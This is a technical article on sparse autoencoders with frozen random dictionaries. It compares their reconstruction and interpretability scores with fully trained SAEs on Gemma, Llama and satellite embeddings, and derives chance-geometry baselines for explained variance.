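Freezing the decoder keeps the output weights random while the hidden layer trains, the reverse of a random-features model. For each token, the encoder picks about 160 of 73,728 fixed directions and gives each a strength. Finding a sparse code for a known dictionary is called sparse inference. Classical algorithms solve this problem separately for each input, in many small steps, while an encoder learns to predict the answer in one pass. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that their SAEs with near-random dictionaries work this way.

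Tang and colleagues show that, for a fixed decoder, the loss is convex in the encoder only as long as the same latents fire on the same model features. Training can change which latents fire, which moves the encoder into a different convex region. A latent may end up firing on entirely different tokens, and training theory classifies that as feature learning. Because this can happen while the decoder is frozen, a high score for a frozen decoder is evidence that random directions suffice, but not that random features do.

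One-pass encoders also have a built-in limit, which *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) explains with an example. Wet grass is evidence for both rain and a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the grass is just as wet as before. The roof's effect on these probabilities depends on whether the grass is wet. An encoder vector takes a single weighted sum of its input, so it cannot represent that dependence.

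Vafaii and colleagues assume that latents are either on or off and that noise is normally distributed. They prove that if a latent's direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it, no function of one weighted sum gives the exact probability that the latent is on. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK, where whether a latent fires depends on all the others. The score of a frozen-decoder SAE therefore reflects the limits of its encoder as well as the quality of its random dictionary, and a better search over the same dictionary might raise the score.

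The table sets the variants side by side. The classification is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem.

| Variant | What trains | Training problem | Can latents come to fire on different tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | Decoder and thresholds | Nearly linear regression on random features | Only through their thresholds |
| Frozen decoder | Encoder | Learned sparse inference with a fixed dictionary | Yes |
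| Soft-frozen decoder | Both, with each column within 37 degrees of its start | Sparse inference with a slightly adjustable dictionary | Yes |
| Full training | Both | Not convex; may be lazy or feature-learning | Yes |

### Which assumptions of lazy theory hold

The architecture of a fully trained SAE does not determine which regime it is in. The standard proofs of laziness apply to smooth, dense networks trained with plain gradient descent, and an SAE differs from that setting in several ways. The calculations that follow are inferences from the published settings.

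**Width.** A wide network is lazy because its kernel averages over so many units that no single unit has much effect on it. In a dense ReLU network with 73,728 units, about 18,000 would fire on both of two perpendicular inputs. In the example SAE, 160 latents fire on each token. If all latents fired independently and equally often, two tokens would share $160^2/73{,}728$, or about 0.35 latents. For most pairs of tokens, both parts of the kernel would be zero, and for the rest they would depend on one or two latents. Real tokens share more latents because some latents fire often and similar passages activate the same ones, but the kernel still averages over far fewer units than in a dense network of the same width.

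The same count affects how far columns need to move. Suppose a token's active latents have equal values and the reconstruction error is as long as the activation itself. If all 73,728 columns could share the correction, each would need to move by about $1/\sqrt{73{,}728}$, or 0.004. With 160 columns, each would need to move by about $1/\sqrt{160}$, or 0.08, which is still a small turn and leaves a cosine of 0.997 with the starting direction. But an average latent fires on about 1.1 million tokens during the run, so whether its column stays near its start depends on whether the corrections from those tokens cancel or add up.

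The linear approximation assumes that a small change in the weights makes a small change in the output. A ReLU latent satisfies this because it switches on at a value of zero. Under TopK, suppose the smallest latent kept has a value of 3.00 and the largest one dropped has 2.99. Lowering the first or raising the second by 0.02 swaps them, and the reconstruction jumps by about $3\sqrt{2}$, or 4.2. JumpReLU latents also jump as they cross their thresholds. The gradient doesn't include these jumps, because it treats the active set as fixed. The linear approximation can hold only while few such swaps occur.

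Fixing decoder columns at unit length has little effect on the kernel at any given moment, because it removes only one of the 2,304 directions in which a column can move. It can matter more over a whole training run, because the encoder then has to make every adjustment of scale.

A latent can be reduced to an encoder weight $p$ and a decoder weight $q$, which in this example start at 10 and 1 and must reach a product of 1. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $p^2 - q^2$ constant, so the weights end near $p = 9.95$ and $q = 0.10$. The kernel, $p^2 + q^2$, falls by only 2%, although $q$ shrinks by 90%. If a rule instead holds $q$ at 1, $p$ must fall from 10 to 1, and $p^2$ falls a hundredfold. In many dimensions, $p^2$ also governs how fast the decoder column turns. The regime therefore depends partly on how large the encoder vectors are at the start relative to the decoder's.

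In the theory, the weights of a wide network move little because each weight's gradient is small, of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. Most SAEs train with Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, and this cancels the factor of $1/\sqrt{m}$. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves by about one learning rate per step, whatever their size. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore limit how far weights can move, and both are known for the example SAE.

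### How far the weights could move

Korznikov and colleagues train on 500 million tokens in batches of 4,098, which makes about 122,000 steps. They use AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0002. A decoder column of length one has 2,304 coordinates with a typical size of 1/48, or 0.021. If every step pushed a coordinate the same way, about 100 steps would be enough to overwrite it:

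$$\frac{0.021}{0.0002} \approx 104.$$

The whole column can move by $0.0002 \times 48$, or about 0.0096, per step, so it could turn 45 degrees in roughly 80 to 100 steps, well within the first 5% of the run, which has about 6,100 steps.

Gradients are noisy, so steps partly cancel. If every step had a random direction, the distance a column moves would grow with the square root of the number of steps. After 6,100 steps it would be about $0.0096 \times 78$, or 0.75, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.8 with the starting direction. Noise alone, at the full learning rate, could therefore move a column about as far as the soft-frozen decoder allows.

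This budget is inferred from Adam's update rule, not measured. It assumes a constant learning rate, so a warm-up period would reduce the early part of it. But the margin is wide enough to rule out the possibility that Korznikov and colleagues report small early movement because the steps were too small to allow more. If a column is still near its start after 6,100 steps, either its gradients did not push it consistently in any direction or it received very few of them.

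### Why rare latents learn slowly

With 160 of 73,728 latents active on each token, the average latent fires on about nine tokens per batch, so it gets a gradient at almost every step. But firing rates vary widely. A latent that fires on one token in a million is active in about one batch out of 244, and it fires about 25 times in the first 5% of the run.

Vafaii and colleagues work out the effect on the decoder. Averaging the loss over all tokens multiplies a latent's gradient by $\rho$, the probability that it is active. For an on-off latent that doesn't overlap with others, and with all latent values held fixed, the decoder direction follows

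$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(d_j - d_j^*) = -\eta\,\rho_j\,(d_j - d_j^*),$$

where $d_j^*$ is the best direction for that latent and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to $\rho_j$. This is the frozen-encoder problem again, and $\rho_j$ plays the part of a kernel eigenvalue. With many overlapping latents, the slowest direction takes at least $\rho_{\max}/\rho_{\min}$ times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. A latent that fires on one token in a million would learn about 2,200 times more slowly than one that fires on one token in 460, the average rate in the example.

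Adam reduces this gap but does not close it. The typical size of a latent's gradient noise grows with $\sqrt{\rho}$, and dividing by it leaves a rate proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$. In the local analysis by Vafaii and colleagues, the ratio between the slowest and fastest directions is then at least the square root of the frequency ratio, or about 47 for the same two latents. (Their own method uses the natural gradient, a rescaled update that cancels $\rho$ under the theorem's assumptions.)

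The theorem takes the latent values as given, but in practice the encoder learns them at the same time, and its errors also matter. Vafaii and colleagues tested how well SAEs detect the rarest quarter of 16,384 known features in synthetic data, on a scale from 0 to 1. BatchTopK scored 0.30, while an SAE that uses matching pursuit scored 0.82. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Much of the difficulty with rare features may therefore come from the encoder.

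A rare latent can also look lazy early in training because it has had little data. It still points along its random starting direction, but its error has not yet fallen, whereas in a lazy run the error would have fallen without much change in direction. Frequent latents in the same dictionary may have turned long before, so averaging the change in direction over all columns can mix latents that have finished learning with others that have barely begun.

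### What theory predicts for fully trained autoencoders

Theorists have solved several simpler autoencoders, and which regime applies depends heavily on the number of hidden units. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (Refinetti and Goldt, 2022) studies networks with a few hidden units and very high-dimensional inputs. Five random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space capture only about 0.5% of the variance of evenly spread data, so such a network has to turn its units toward directions that capture more. Refinetti and Goldt therefore do not use tangent-kernel theory.

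In their equations, the units learn the leading principal components one after another, each at a speed that depends on the variance along it, and the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. The equations closely matched training on 10,000 greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. But ordinary gradient descent finds only the space that the leading components span, not the components themselves, because any rotation of the axes within that space gives the same squared error.

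An SAE is at the other extreme. Its 73,728 columns span the 2,304-dimensional space many times over from the start, so they can cover it without moving.

For very wide autoencoders, lazy training is a theorem. Nguyen and colleagues scale the output by $1/\sqrt{mn}$ and show that gradient descent can fit all $N$ training inputs while the kernel stays close to its starting value. The required width is, up to constants and the allowed probability of failure,

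$$m \gtrsim \frac{N^5 n^4 \lambda}{\lambda_0^4} \;\;\text{(encoder only)}, \qquad m \gtrsim \frac{N n \lambda^3}{\lambda_0^4} \;\;\text{(both halves)}.$$

Here $\lambda$, which lies between 1 and $N$, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between training inputs, and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a related kernel matrix. Training both the encoder and the decoder needs far less width because the decoder's part of the kernel changes smoothly as the weights move. The encoder's part depends on which units are on, so it jumps when a unit turns on or off. In an SAE with TopK or JumpReLU, the latent values also jump, so the decoder's part no longer changes smoothly.

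For the example SAE, $N$ times $n$ alone is about 1.2 trillion, roughly 16 million times the number of latents. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that this SAE is lazy, though it doesn't rule that out.

An infinitely wide lazy autoencoder would be of little use for interpretation because it in effect stores its training examples. Nguyen and colleagues show that it reconstructs a new input by mixing its training inputs, as any kernel regression does. If it is trained on a single activation and then given a perpendicular one, it returns 0.16 times the training activation, plus noise from its random initialization.

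*Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens* (Nguyen, 2021, not the Nguyen of the joint-training paper) solves for how a wide ReLU autoencoder trains under mean-field scaling. The autoencoder uses the same vectors in its encoder and decoder, and its data are normally distributed. The hidden vectors start as random draws with spread $r_0$ in every direction. During training they continue to look like random draws, but their spread along each principal axis of the data grows, fastest where the variance is largest. With no penalty on the weights, the spread along every axis ends at $\sqrt{2}$. The network then reproduces every input perfectly but, in Nguyen's view, has learned no representation.

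A further inference from the same equations is that every hidden vector points exactly in its original direction once all the spreads are equal again, because its coordinate along each axis grows in proportion to the spread along that axis. In one of Nguyen's simulations $r_0$ was 0.2, so the vectors became about seven times longer and the kernel about 50 times larger. The typical cosine between a vector and its starting direction would be about 0.8 at the intermediate point where Nguyen suggests one might stop, and would return to 1 by the end. This run is far from lazy, but anyone who compared only the first and last directions would conclude that the vectors had not moved.

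With a penalty on the squared weights, axes whose variance falls below a cutoff shrink to zero, and the others remain at reduced strength. In a simulation with 500 dimensions, the 50 axes with high variance remained and the other 450 disappeared. The regime is feature-learning, and the hidden vectors reflect the data in that they lie in the remaining 50-dimensional space. Their directions within that space are still random, much like those from a covariance initialization.

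Normally distributed data contain no sparse directions, and none of these analyses limits how many units may be active. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, however, study data built from a sparse dictionary and prove that the expected gradient is nearly zero close to the true dictionary. Their theorem does not establish whether training from random weights gets that close.

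## How well a random dictionary reconstructs activations

Theory does not determine how much an SAE gains from learning its dictionary, but we can measure the gain directly by freezing the dictionary at random values, training everything else, and comparing the reconstructions with those of a fully trained SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAEs with a frozen random decoder explain 43% or 57% of the variance, depending on the kind of random direction, while fully trained ones explain 85%. The 43% is close to what simple geometry predicts for any data, including pure noise.

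### Random dictionaries in computer vision

Computer vision researchers made the same kind of comparison fifteen years earlier. *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011) separated learning a dictionary from using it to encode an image, two steps that usually went together. Coates and Ng built dictionaries of 1,600 directions for colour patches six pixels square, or 108 numbers per patch. Several came from learning algorithms, one consisted of patches picked at random from the data, and one was random noise.

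They then paired every dictionary with several encoders. The sparse coding encoder searches for the best L1-penalized code for each patch. The soft-threshold encoder takes the dot product of the patch with each direction, subtracts a fixed number and sets negative results to zero, so it is almost the same as a ReLU encoder that copies the decoder's directions. A linear classifier trained on the codes had to sort CIFAR-10 photographs by class. Its accuracy in cross-validation was:

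| Dictionary | Sparse coding encoder | Soft-threshold encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Random patches | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned by sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Learned by matching pursuit (10 directions per patch) | 79.0% | 79.4% |

With random patches and a soft threshold, the threshold is the only parameter to tune before the classifier. This system scored 79.1% on the official test images, one point below the best learned dictionary of the same size. Coates and Ng concluded that the encoder matters more than the dictionary, which only needs to cover the input space roughly, with a few directions near any given patch. They expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries, which cannot cover the space as easily.

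Random noise did 2.6 to 4.9 points worse than random patches. Coates and Ng had whitened the patches so that the data varied equally in every direction, which means isotropic noise already matched their covariance. The gap must therefore come from structure in real patches that the covariance does not capture. With the sparse coding encoder, the gap was wider on Caltech 101, a set of object photographs where they encoded unwhitened image descriptors. Noise reached 67.2%, while random descriptors and a learned dictionary both reached 72.6%.

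These are classification scores. A classifier can combine thousands of weak clues without reconstructing the patch, so a dictionary that is good enough for classification may still reconstruct badly.

In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) studied why some untrained networks recognize objects nearly as well as trained ones. Their networks slide a small filter across an image and add up the squares of neighbouring responses. They proved that, whatever the filter, this sum responds almost as strongly as it can to a wave at the filter's strongest frequency. With a small simplification at the edges of the image, the position of the wave's crests doesn't affect the sum. Even a random filter therefore produces a unit that is selective for frequency and tolerant of small shifts, both useful for recognizing objects. When they used a different random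 filter at each position, so that the proof no longer applied, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points on NORB, a set of toy photographs, and by 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a classifier working from raw pixels scored 28.2%, the best random network 53.2% and the best trained network 59.5%. Most of the improvement over raw pixels came from the architecture. Saxe and colleagues suggested reporting the score of random weights alongside that of trained ones, to separate the architecture's contribution from that of learning.

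### Freezing one half of an SAE

Korznikov and colleagues applied this kind of control to SAEs in February 2026 and later revised their paper. They used residual-stream activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. The expansion factor was always 32, so the dictionary for Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations had 131,072 latents. They trained on 500 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and each run took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. They used the same data, in the same order, and the same hyperparameters for the frozen and fully trained SAEs.

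They tried five levels of L0 between 80 and 320 with one seed each, and ran three seeds at an L0 of 160. The explained variances below are averages over those three seeds. Each frozen variant comes in an isotropic and a covariance version.

| Activations | SAE type | Fully trained | Frozen decoder, isotropic | Frozen decoder, covariance | Frozen encoder, isotropic | Frozen encoder, covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
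| Gemma, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 0.852 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.475 | 0.112 |
| Gemma, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 0.852 | 0.457 | 0.578 | 0.609 | −0.017 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | BatchTopK | 0.887 | 0.404 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.523 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | JumpReLU | 0.887 | 0.432 | 0.543 | 0.590 | 0.512 |
| Llama, layer 16 | BatchTopK | 0.805 | 0.268 | 0.426 | 0.424 | 0.408 |
| Llama, layer 16 | JumpReLU | 0.805 | 0.291 | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.414 |

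No fully frozen variant reconstructs activations nearly as well as a fully trained SAE. At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 43% for a frozen decoder with covariance directions and 57% for one with isotropic directions. Results vary little across seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.004 in all but one cell, and in significance tests full training beat every frozen variant on explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues argue that frozen SAEs perform comparably to trained ones, but their argument for reconstruction depends on the soft-frozen decoder, whose explained variance is 0.785 at the same layer. The case for fully frozen SAEs depends on their scores for probing, editing and interpretability.

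The choice of initialization also slightly favors the frozen variants. In their main comparisons, Korznikov and colleagues use the initialization that worked best for each variant, covariance for the frozen decoder and isotropic for the frozen encoder. This is a reasonable way to build a strong baseline, but it means that the frozen decoder that scores 0.570 in those comparisons contains information about the data.

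Three of the cells look like failed runs, so they are poor evidence about what random directions can do. The JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-initialized frozen decoder scored 0.000 on Llama, with no variation between seeds, and its latents did no better than chance on any classification test. Probably none of its latents fired, so it returned the same vector for every token. At layer 12 of Gemma, frozen encoders with covariance initialization scored 0.112 and −0.017, although the same setup scored more than 0.5 at layer 19. The score of −0.017 also varied far more between seeds than any other (a standard deviation of 0.076).

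JumpReLU helps the frozen encoder more than the frozen decoder. It raises the isotropic frozen encoder's score from 0.475 to 0.609 at layer 12, and from 0.562 to 0.590 at layer 19. This is probably because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. When the encoder vectors are frozen, the tokens a latent fires on can only be changed through the thresholds, and a single threshold shared by all 73,728 latents gives much less control.

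### What chance geometry gives

A short calculation, not taken from any of the published papers, gives a baseline for judging how surprising it is that random directions explain 43% of the variance. It involves no training. Out of $m$ random directions, it takes the $k$ that best match each activation, adds them in proportion to how well they match, and rescales the sum.

Let $x$ be an activation with the mean subtracted, and scale it to length one. The dot product of $x$ with a random unit vector $d_j$ in $n$ dimensions is very nearly $Z_j/\sqrt{n}$, where $Z_j$ is a standard normal variable. Choosing the $k$ largest of $m$ such products amounts to keeping every direction with $Z_j$ above a cut-off $t$, where $t$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $k/m$. The reconstruction is

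$$\hat{x} = c \sum_{j\ \text{chosen}} \frac{Z_j}{\sqrt{n}}\, d_j,$$

with a scale $c$ still to be determined.

Split each chosen $d_j$ into a part along $x$ and a part perpendicular to it. The part along $x$ has length $Z_j/\sqrt{n}$, so the parts along $x$ add up to $c\,s$, where

$$s = \sum_{j\ \text{chosen}} \frac{Z_j^2}{n} \approx \frac{k}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z^2 \mid Z > t\big].$$

The perpendicular parts have length close to one and point in unrelated directions. Their squared lengths add, which gives $c^2 s$ in total. The squared error is therefore

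$$(1 - c\,s)^2 + c^2 s.$$

It is smallest at $c = 1/(1+s)$, where it equals $1/(1+s)$. The explained variance is what remains:

$$\text{explained variance} = \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

For a normal variable, the average of $Z^2$ above the cut-off is $1 + t\,\varphi(t)\,m/k$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For Gemma, with $n = 2{,}304$, $m = 73{,}728$ and $k = 160$, the chosen fraction $k/m$ is 0.00217 and the cut-off is 2.85. The average of $Z^2$ above it is about 9.98, so

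$$s = \frac{160}{2304} \times 9.98 \approx 0.69, \qquad \frac{s}{1+s} \approx 0.41.$$

For Llama, with $n = 4{,}096$ and $m = 131{,}072$, the cut-off is 3.03, the average is 11.0, $s$ is 0.43, and the explained variance is 0.30.

Isotropic frozen decoders have measured scores of 0.40 to 0.46 on Gemma and 0.27 to 0.29 on Llama. The only property of the activations that the calculation uses is their dimension, so it gives 0.41 for both Gemma layers and would give the same for random noise of that dimension. An isotropic frozen decoder's score therefore provides almost no information about what the language model represents.

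Most of the predicted score of 0.41 comes from selecting the directions that best match each activation. Choosing 160 directions without looking at the activation would explain only $160/2304$, or 7%, even with the best possible strengths. Selection makes the typical squared match ten times larger. The score depends more on the number of active latents than on the size of the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary raises it from 0.41 to 0.44, while doubling $k$ to 320 raises it to 0.55.

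The calculation describes an SAE whose encoder is a copy of its random decoder, as in the usual matched start, but scaled by $c$. For Gemma the best $c$ is 0.59. Without that shrinkage, error from the perpendicular parts lowers the explained variance to 0.21. An encoder around a frozen isotropic decoder can therefore reach 0.41 on Gemma by learning only $c$. In these experiments, training the encoder's 170 million weights added at most 0.05 on Gemma and nothing on Llama, where the scores are slightly below the calculated value.

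Training the decoder around a random encoder gains more. By the same reasoning, an SAE with both halves random would start from 0.41 on Gemma, and the isotropic frozen encoders end between 0.475 and 0.609. On Llama, they go from 0.30 to between 0.424 and 0.473. The decoder can learn where the data vary. Training either half alone still falls well short of the 0.85 reached by training both.

### How far a better encoder could go

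The scores may be this close to the calculation because the encoder is weak. A one-pass encoder does not search for sets of directions whose perpendicular parts cancel, and an algorithm that did would get a better reconstruction from the same dictionary. A counting argument (again not from the published papers) gives an estimate of how large the improvement could be.

The best fit to an activation using 160 random directions out of 73,728 explains 7% of it on average, but there are about $10^{494}$ such sets, and a few do far better. The share that a random set explains follows a beta distribution with parameters $k/2$ and $(n-k)/2$, here 80 and 1,072. Active latents have positive values, so a set is usable only if its best fit has all positive strengths, which by symmetry has probability $2^{-160}$. The expected number of usable sets that explain at least a given share of the activation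 is the total number of sets, times the probability that a random set explains that much, times $2^{-160}$. This number drops below one at a share of about 0.70 for Gemma and 0.51 for Llama.

Even a perfect search through an isotropic random dictionary would therefore stop at about 0.70 on Gemma, well short of the 0.85 to 0.89 that full training reaches. On Llama the comparison is 0.51 against 0.805. The estimate assumes exactly 160 active latents on every token. BatchTopK and JumpReLU could do somewhat better by spending more latents on the tokens with the longest activations, but hardly enough to close gaps of this size. Training must therefore give the decoder directions that fit the activations better than isotropic random ones do. Whether those directions are model features is a separate matter. (The soft-frozen decoder also scores above 0.70, so the limited movement it allows is doing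 real work.)

### Why matching the covariance helps

This limit does not apply to a frozen decoder whose directions are sampled to match the covariance of the activations, because those directions are not isotropic. With BatchTopK, this decoder scores 0.14 to 0.16 higher than an isotropic one on all three sets of activations.

An isotropic dictionary uses up much of its capacity on parts of the space where activations vary little, while a covariance dictionary has closer matches because it concentrates where they vary most. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the variances along the principal axes of the data, the mean squared cosine between an activation and a random direction rises from $1/n$ to roughly

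$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}.$$

When all the variances are equal, this expression is again $1/n$. If half of Gemma's 2,304 axes had nine times the variance of the other half, it would equal about $1/1{,}405$, and the typical cosine would rise from 1/48 to about 1/37. A dictionary of this kind behaves somewhat as if the space had fewer dimensions.

For the isotropic formula to produce the measured score of 0.570 with the same dictionary size and L0, the activations would need about 1,200 dimensions instead of 2,304. Llama's score of 0.426 corresponds to about 2,400 dimensions instead of 4,096. These figures only illustrate the size of the gain. The formula is not exact for unequal variances, because the chosen directions then lean toward the high-variance axes as well as toward the activation.

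For BatchTopK on all three sets of activations, the covariance accounts for about 30% of the reconstruction gap between an isotropic frozen decoder and full training. Anyone can compute the covariance from a sample of activations without training an SAE, and it contains no information about sparse directions. The other 70% must come from structure beyond the covariance, or from the decoder and encoder adapting to each other.

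The same initialization hurts the frozen encoder, even in the runs that did not fail. On Llama, for example, BatchTopK falls from 0.424 to 0.408. Korznikov and colleagues do not explain this. One possibility is that encoder vectors drawn to match the covariance respond mostly to the few axes with the highest variance. The latents would then carry little information about the remaining axes, and no decoder could recover the missing information.

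### Frozen dictionaries for satellite data

In November 2026, Benson, Yang and Reichstein independently tested the frozen decoder on a very different kind of activation in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied models that turn satellite images into a vector for each small piece of land, mainly AlphaEarth, a Google model that gives every ten-metre square a vector of 64 numbers for each year. They trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active per square. Their frozen baseline was a BatchTopK SAE with random isotropic decoder directions.

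They also compared the SAEs with principal component analysis, using the first 16 components. The work on Gemma and Llama doesn't include this comparison.

| Method, about 16 active directions | AlphaEarth (64 dimensions) | Tessera (128 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 principal components | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| Frozen random decoder | 0.775 | 0.534 |
| Best 16 principal components for each input | 0.88 | 0.72 |
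| Fully trained BatchTopK | 0.973 | 0.919 |

On AlphaEarth, 16 of 1,024 random directions explain more variance than the best 16 fixed directions, because a different 16 can be used for each square. The third row applies the same kind of selection to principal components, keeping the 16 largest of all 64 (or 128) coefficients for each input. This raises the AlphaEarth score to 0.88, so when directions are selected for each input, 64 fitted to the data explain more variance than 1,024 random ones. Benson and colleagues estimate that choosing components for each input accounts for 67% of the trained SAE's advantage over fixed components on AlphaEarth and 50% on Tessera.

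Training the dictionary still makes a large difference. On AlphaEarth, the trained SAE leaves 2.7% of the variance unexplained and the frozen one leaves 22%, about eight times as much. Among other things, training turns directions toward the axes of highest variance. In another SAE trained on the same data, the cosine between a leading principal component and its closest dictionary direction was 0.51 to 0.79 for five of the top six components, compared with about 0.41 for the closest of 1,024 random directions.

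The random dictionary's advantage over principal components does not carry over to wider embeddings. Benson and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more models with 320 or 768 dimensions, and the frozen random dictionary did worse than principal components on all three. The worst case was the 768-dimensional Copernicus-FM. With 16 active directions, the random dictionary explained 0.124 of the variance, compared with 0.676 for fixed principal components and 0.874 for the trained SAE. A few components hold most of the variance in that embedding, and isotropic directions cannot exploit this.

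These experiments also allow a further test of the chance calculation, at different dimensions and dictionary sizes:

| Activations | $n$ | $m$ | $k$ | $k/n$ | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus-FM | 768 | 1,024 | 16 | 2% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| OlmoEarth | 768 | 4,096 | 16 | 2% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 160 | 4% | 0.30 | 0.27–0.29 |
| MMEarth | 320 | 4,096 | 16 | 5% | 0.31 | 0.33 |
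| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 7% | 0.41 | 0.40–0.46 |
| Tessera | 128 | 1,024 | 16 | 13% | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| MMEarth | 320 | 4,096 | 80 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| OlmoEarth | 768 | 4,096 | 192 | 25% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Copernicus-FM | 768 | 1,024 | 192 | 25% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 1,024 | 16 | 25% | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The calculated score is within a few hundredths of the measured one when the number of active latents is less than about a tenth of the number of dimensions. Above that, trained encoders score 0.04 to 0.16 higher than the calculation. With more active directions per dimension, an encoder has more freedom to choose strengths that make the directions' unwanted parts cancel, and trained encoders apparently learn to do some of this. The gain is largest for AlphaEarth, so training the encoder contributes more to its score of 0.78 than to Gemma's 0.43.

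## What interpretability scores show when directions are random

Explained variance clearly separates SAEs with a random dictionary from fully trained ones, but Korznikov and colleagues found much smaller gaps on AutoInterp, sparse probing and RAVEL. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, a single latent from an SAE with a frozen random decoder classifies text with 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for a latent from a trained SAE. However, AutoInterp and sparse probing do not depend on the decoder directions. RAVEL does, and at layer 12 its scores for frozen and trained decoders differ widely, with trained decoders scoring higher.

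### How the three scores work

AutoInterp tests whether a short description of a latent is enough to predict when it fires. For each SAE, Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 latents at random, leaving out any that fire on fewer than one token in a million. They then followed these steps for each latent:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 of the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and asked for a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
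2. They gave a second copy of the model this description and 100 passages. The latent fires on 50 of them, at varying strengths, and not on the other 50.
3. The second copy predicted, for each passage, whether the latent fires. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear pattern or that its description was poor. Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They show a person or a language model five passages, four of which activate the latent, and ask for the odd one out. People were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

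Paulo and Belrose also used the human results on 105 latents to check the scores that rely on descriptions. When a language model predicted whether a latent fires anywhere in a passage, its scores correlated with people's at only 0.48. When it judged whether the latent fires on particular highlighted words, a method called fuzzing, the correlation was 0.77. The first method is the version of AutoInterp that Korznikov and colleagues use in their experiments on frozen SAEs, so their scores are a fairly weak guide to what people find interpretable.

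Sparse probing tests whether a few latents track a known concept. Researchers take labelled texts, such as biographies labelled by profession, and find the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without a given label. They then train a linear classifier on only those latents. With $k=1$, called top-1 probing, the classifier is a threshold on one latent. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the accuracy over five kinds of label: profession, product type and sentiment, human language, programming language, and news topic. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. They point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

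RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can edit one fact without disturbing others. Suppose the aim is to make the language model place Paris in Japan while leaving the other things it has learned about Paris alone. The SAE encodes the activation at the word "Paris" and, separately, the activation at "Tokyo". A trained mask selects a set $M$ of latents that will take their values from Tokyo, and the decoder builds a new activation:

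$$\hat{x}_{\text{edit}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \in M} z_j(\text{Tokyo})\,d_j + \sum_{j \notin M} z_j(\text{Paris})\,d_j.$$

The language model continues from this activation. The cause score measures how often its answer about the country changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often its other answers, such as which language people speak in Paris, stay the same. The RAVEL score is the average of the two.

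### The scores of the frozen variants

The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Top-1 probing | Top-5 probing | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
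| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.669 ± 0.010 | 0.768 ± 0.013 | 0.562 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results. The scores were closest in top-1 probing, where an SAE with an isotropic frozen decoder scored 0.702 and a fully trained SAE scored 0.704.

On AutoInterp, the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues ran this test only once per SAE, so the variation between runs is unknown.

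The frozen encoder did much worse on AutoInterp, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, but that is still far more than chance would produce. With a useless description, the share of correct predictions over 100 passages would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so fewer than one latent in 10,000 would score above 0.7.

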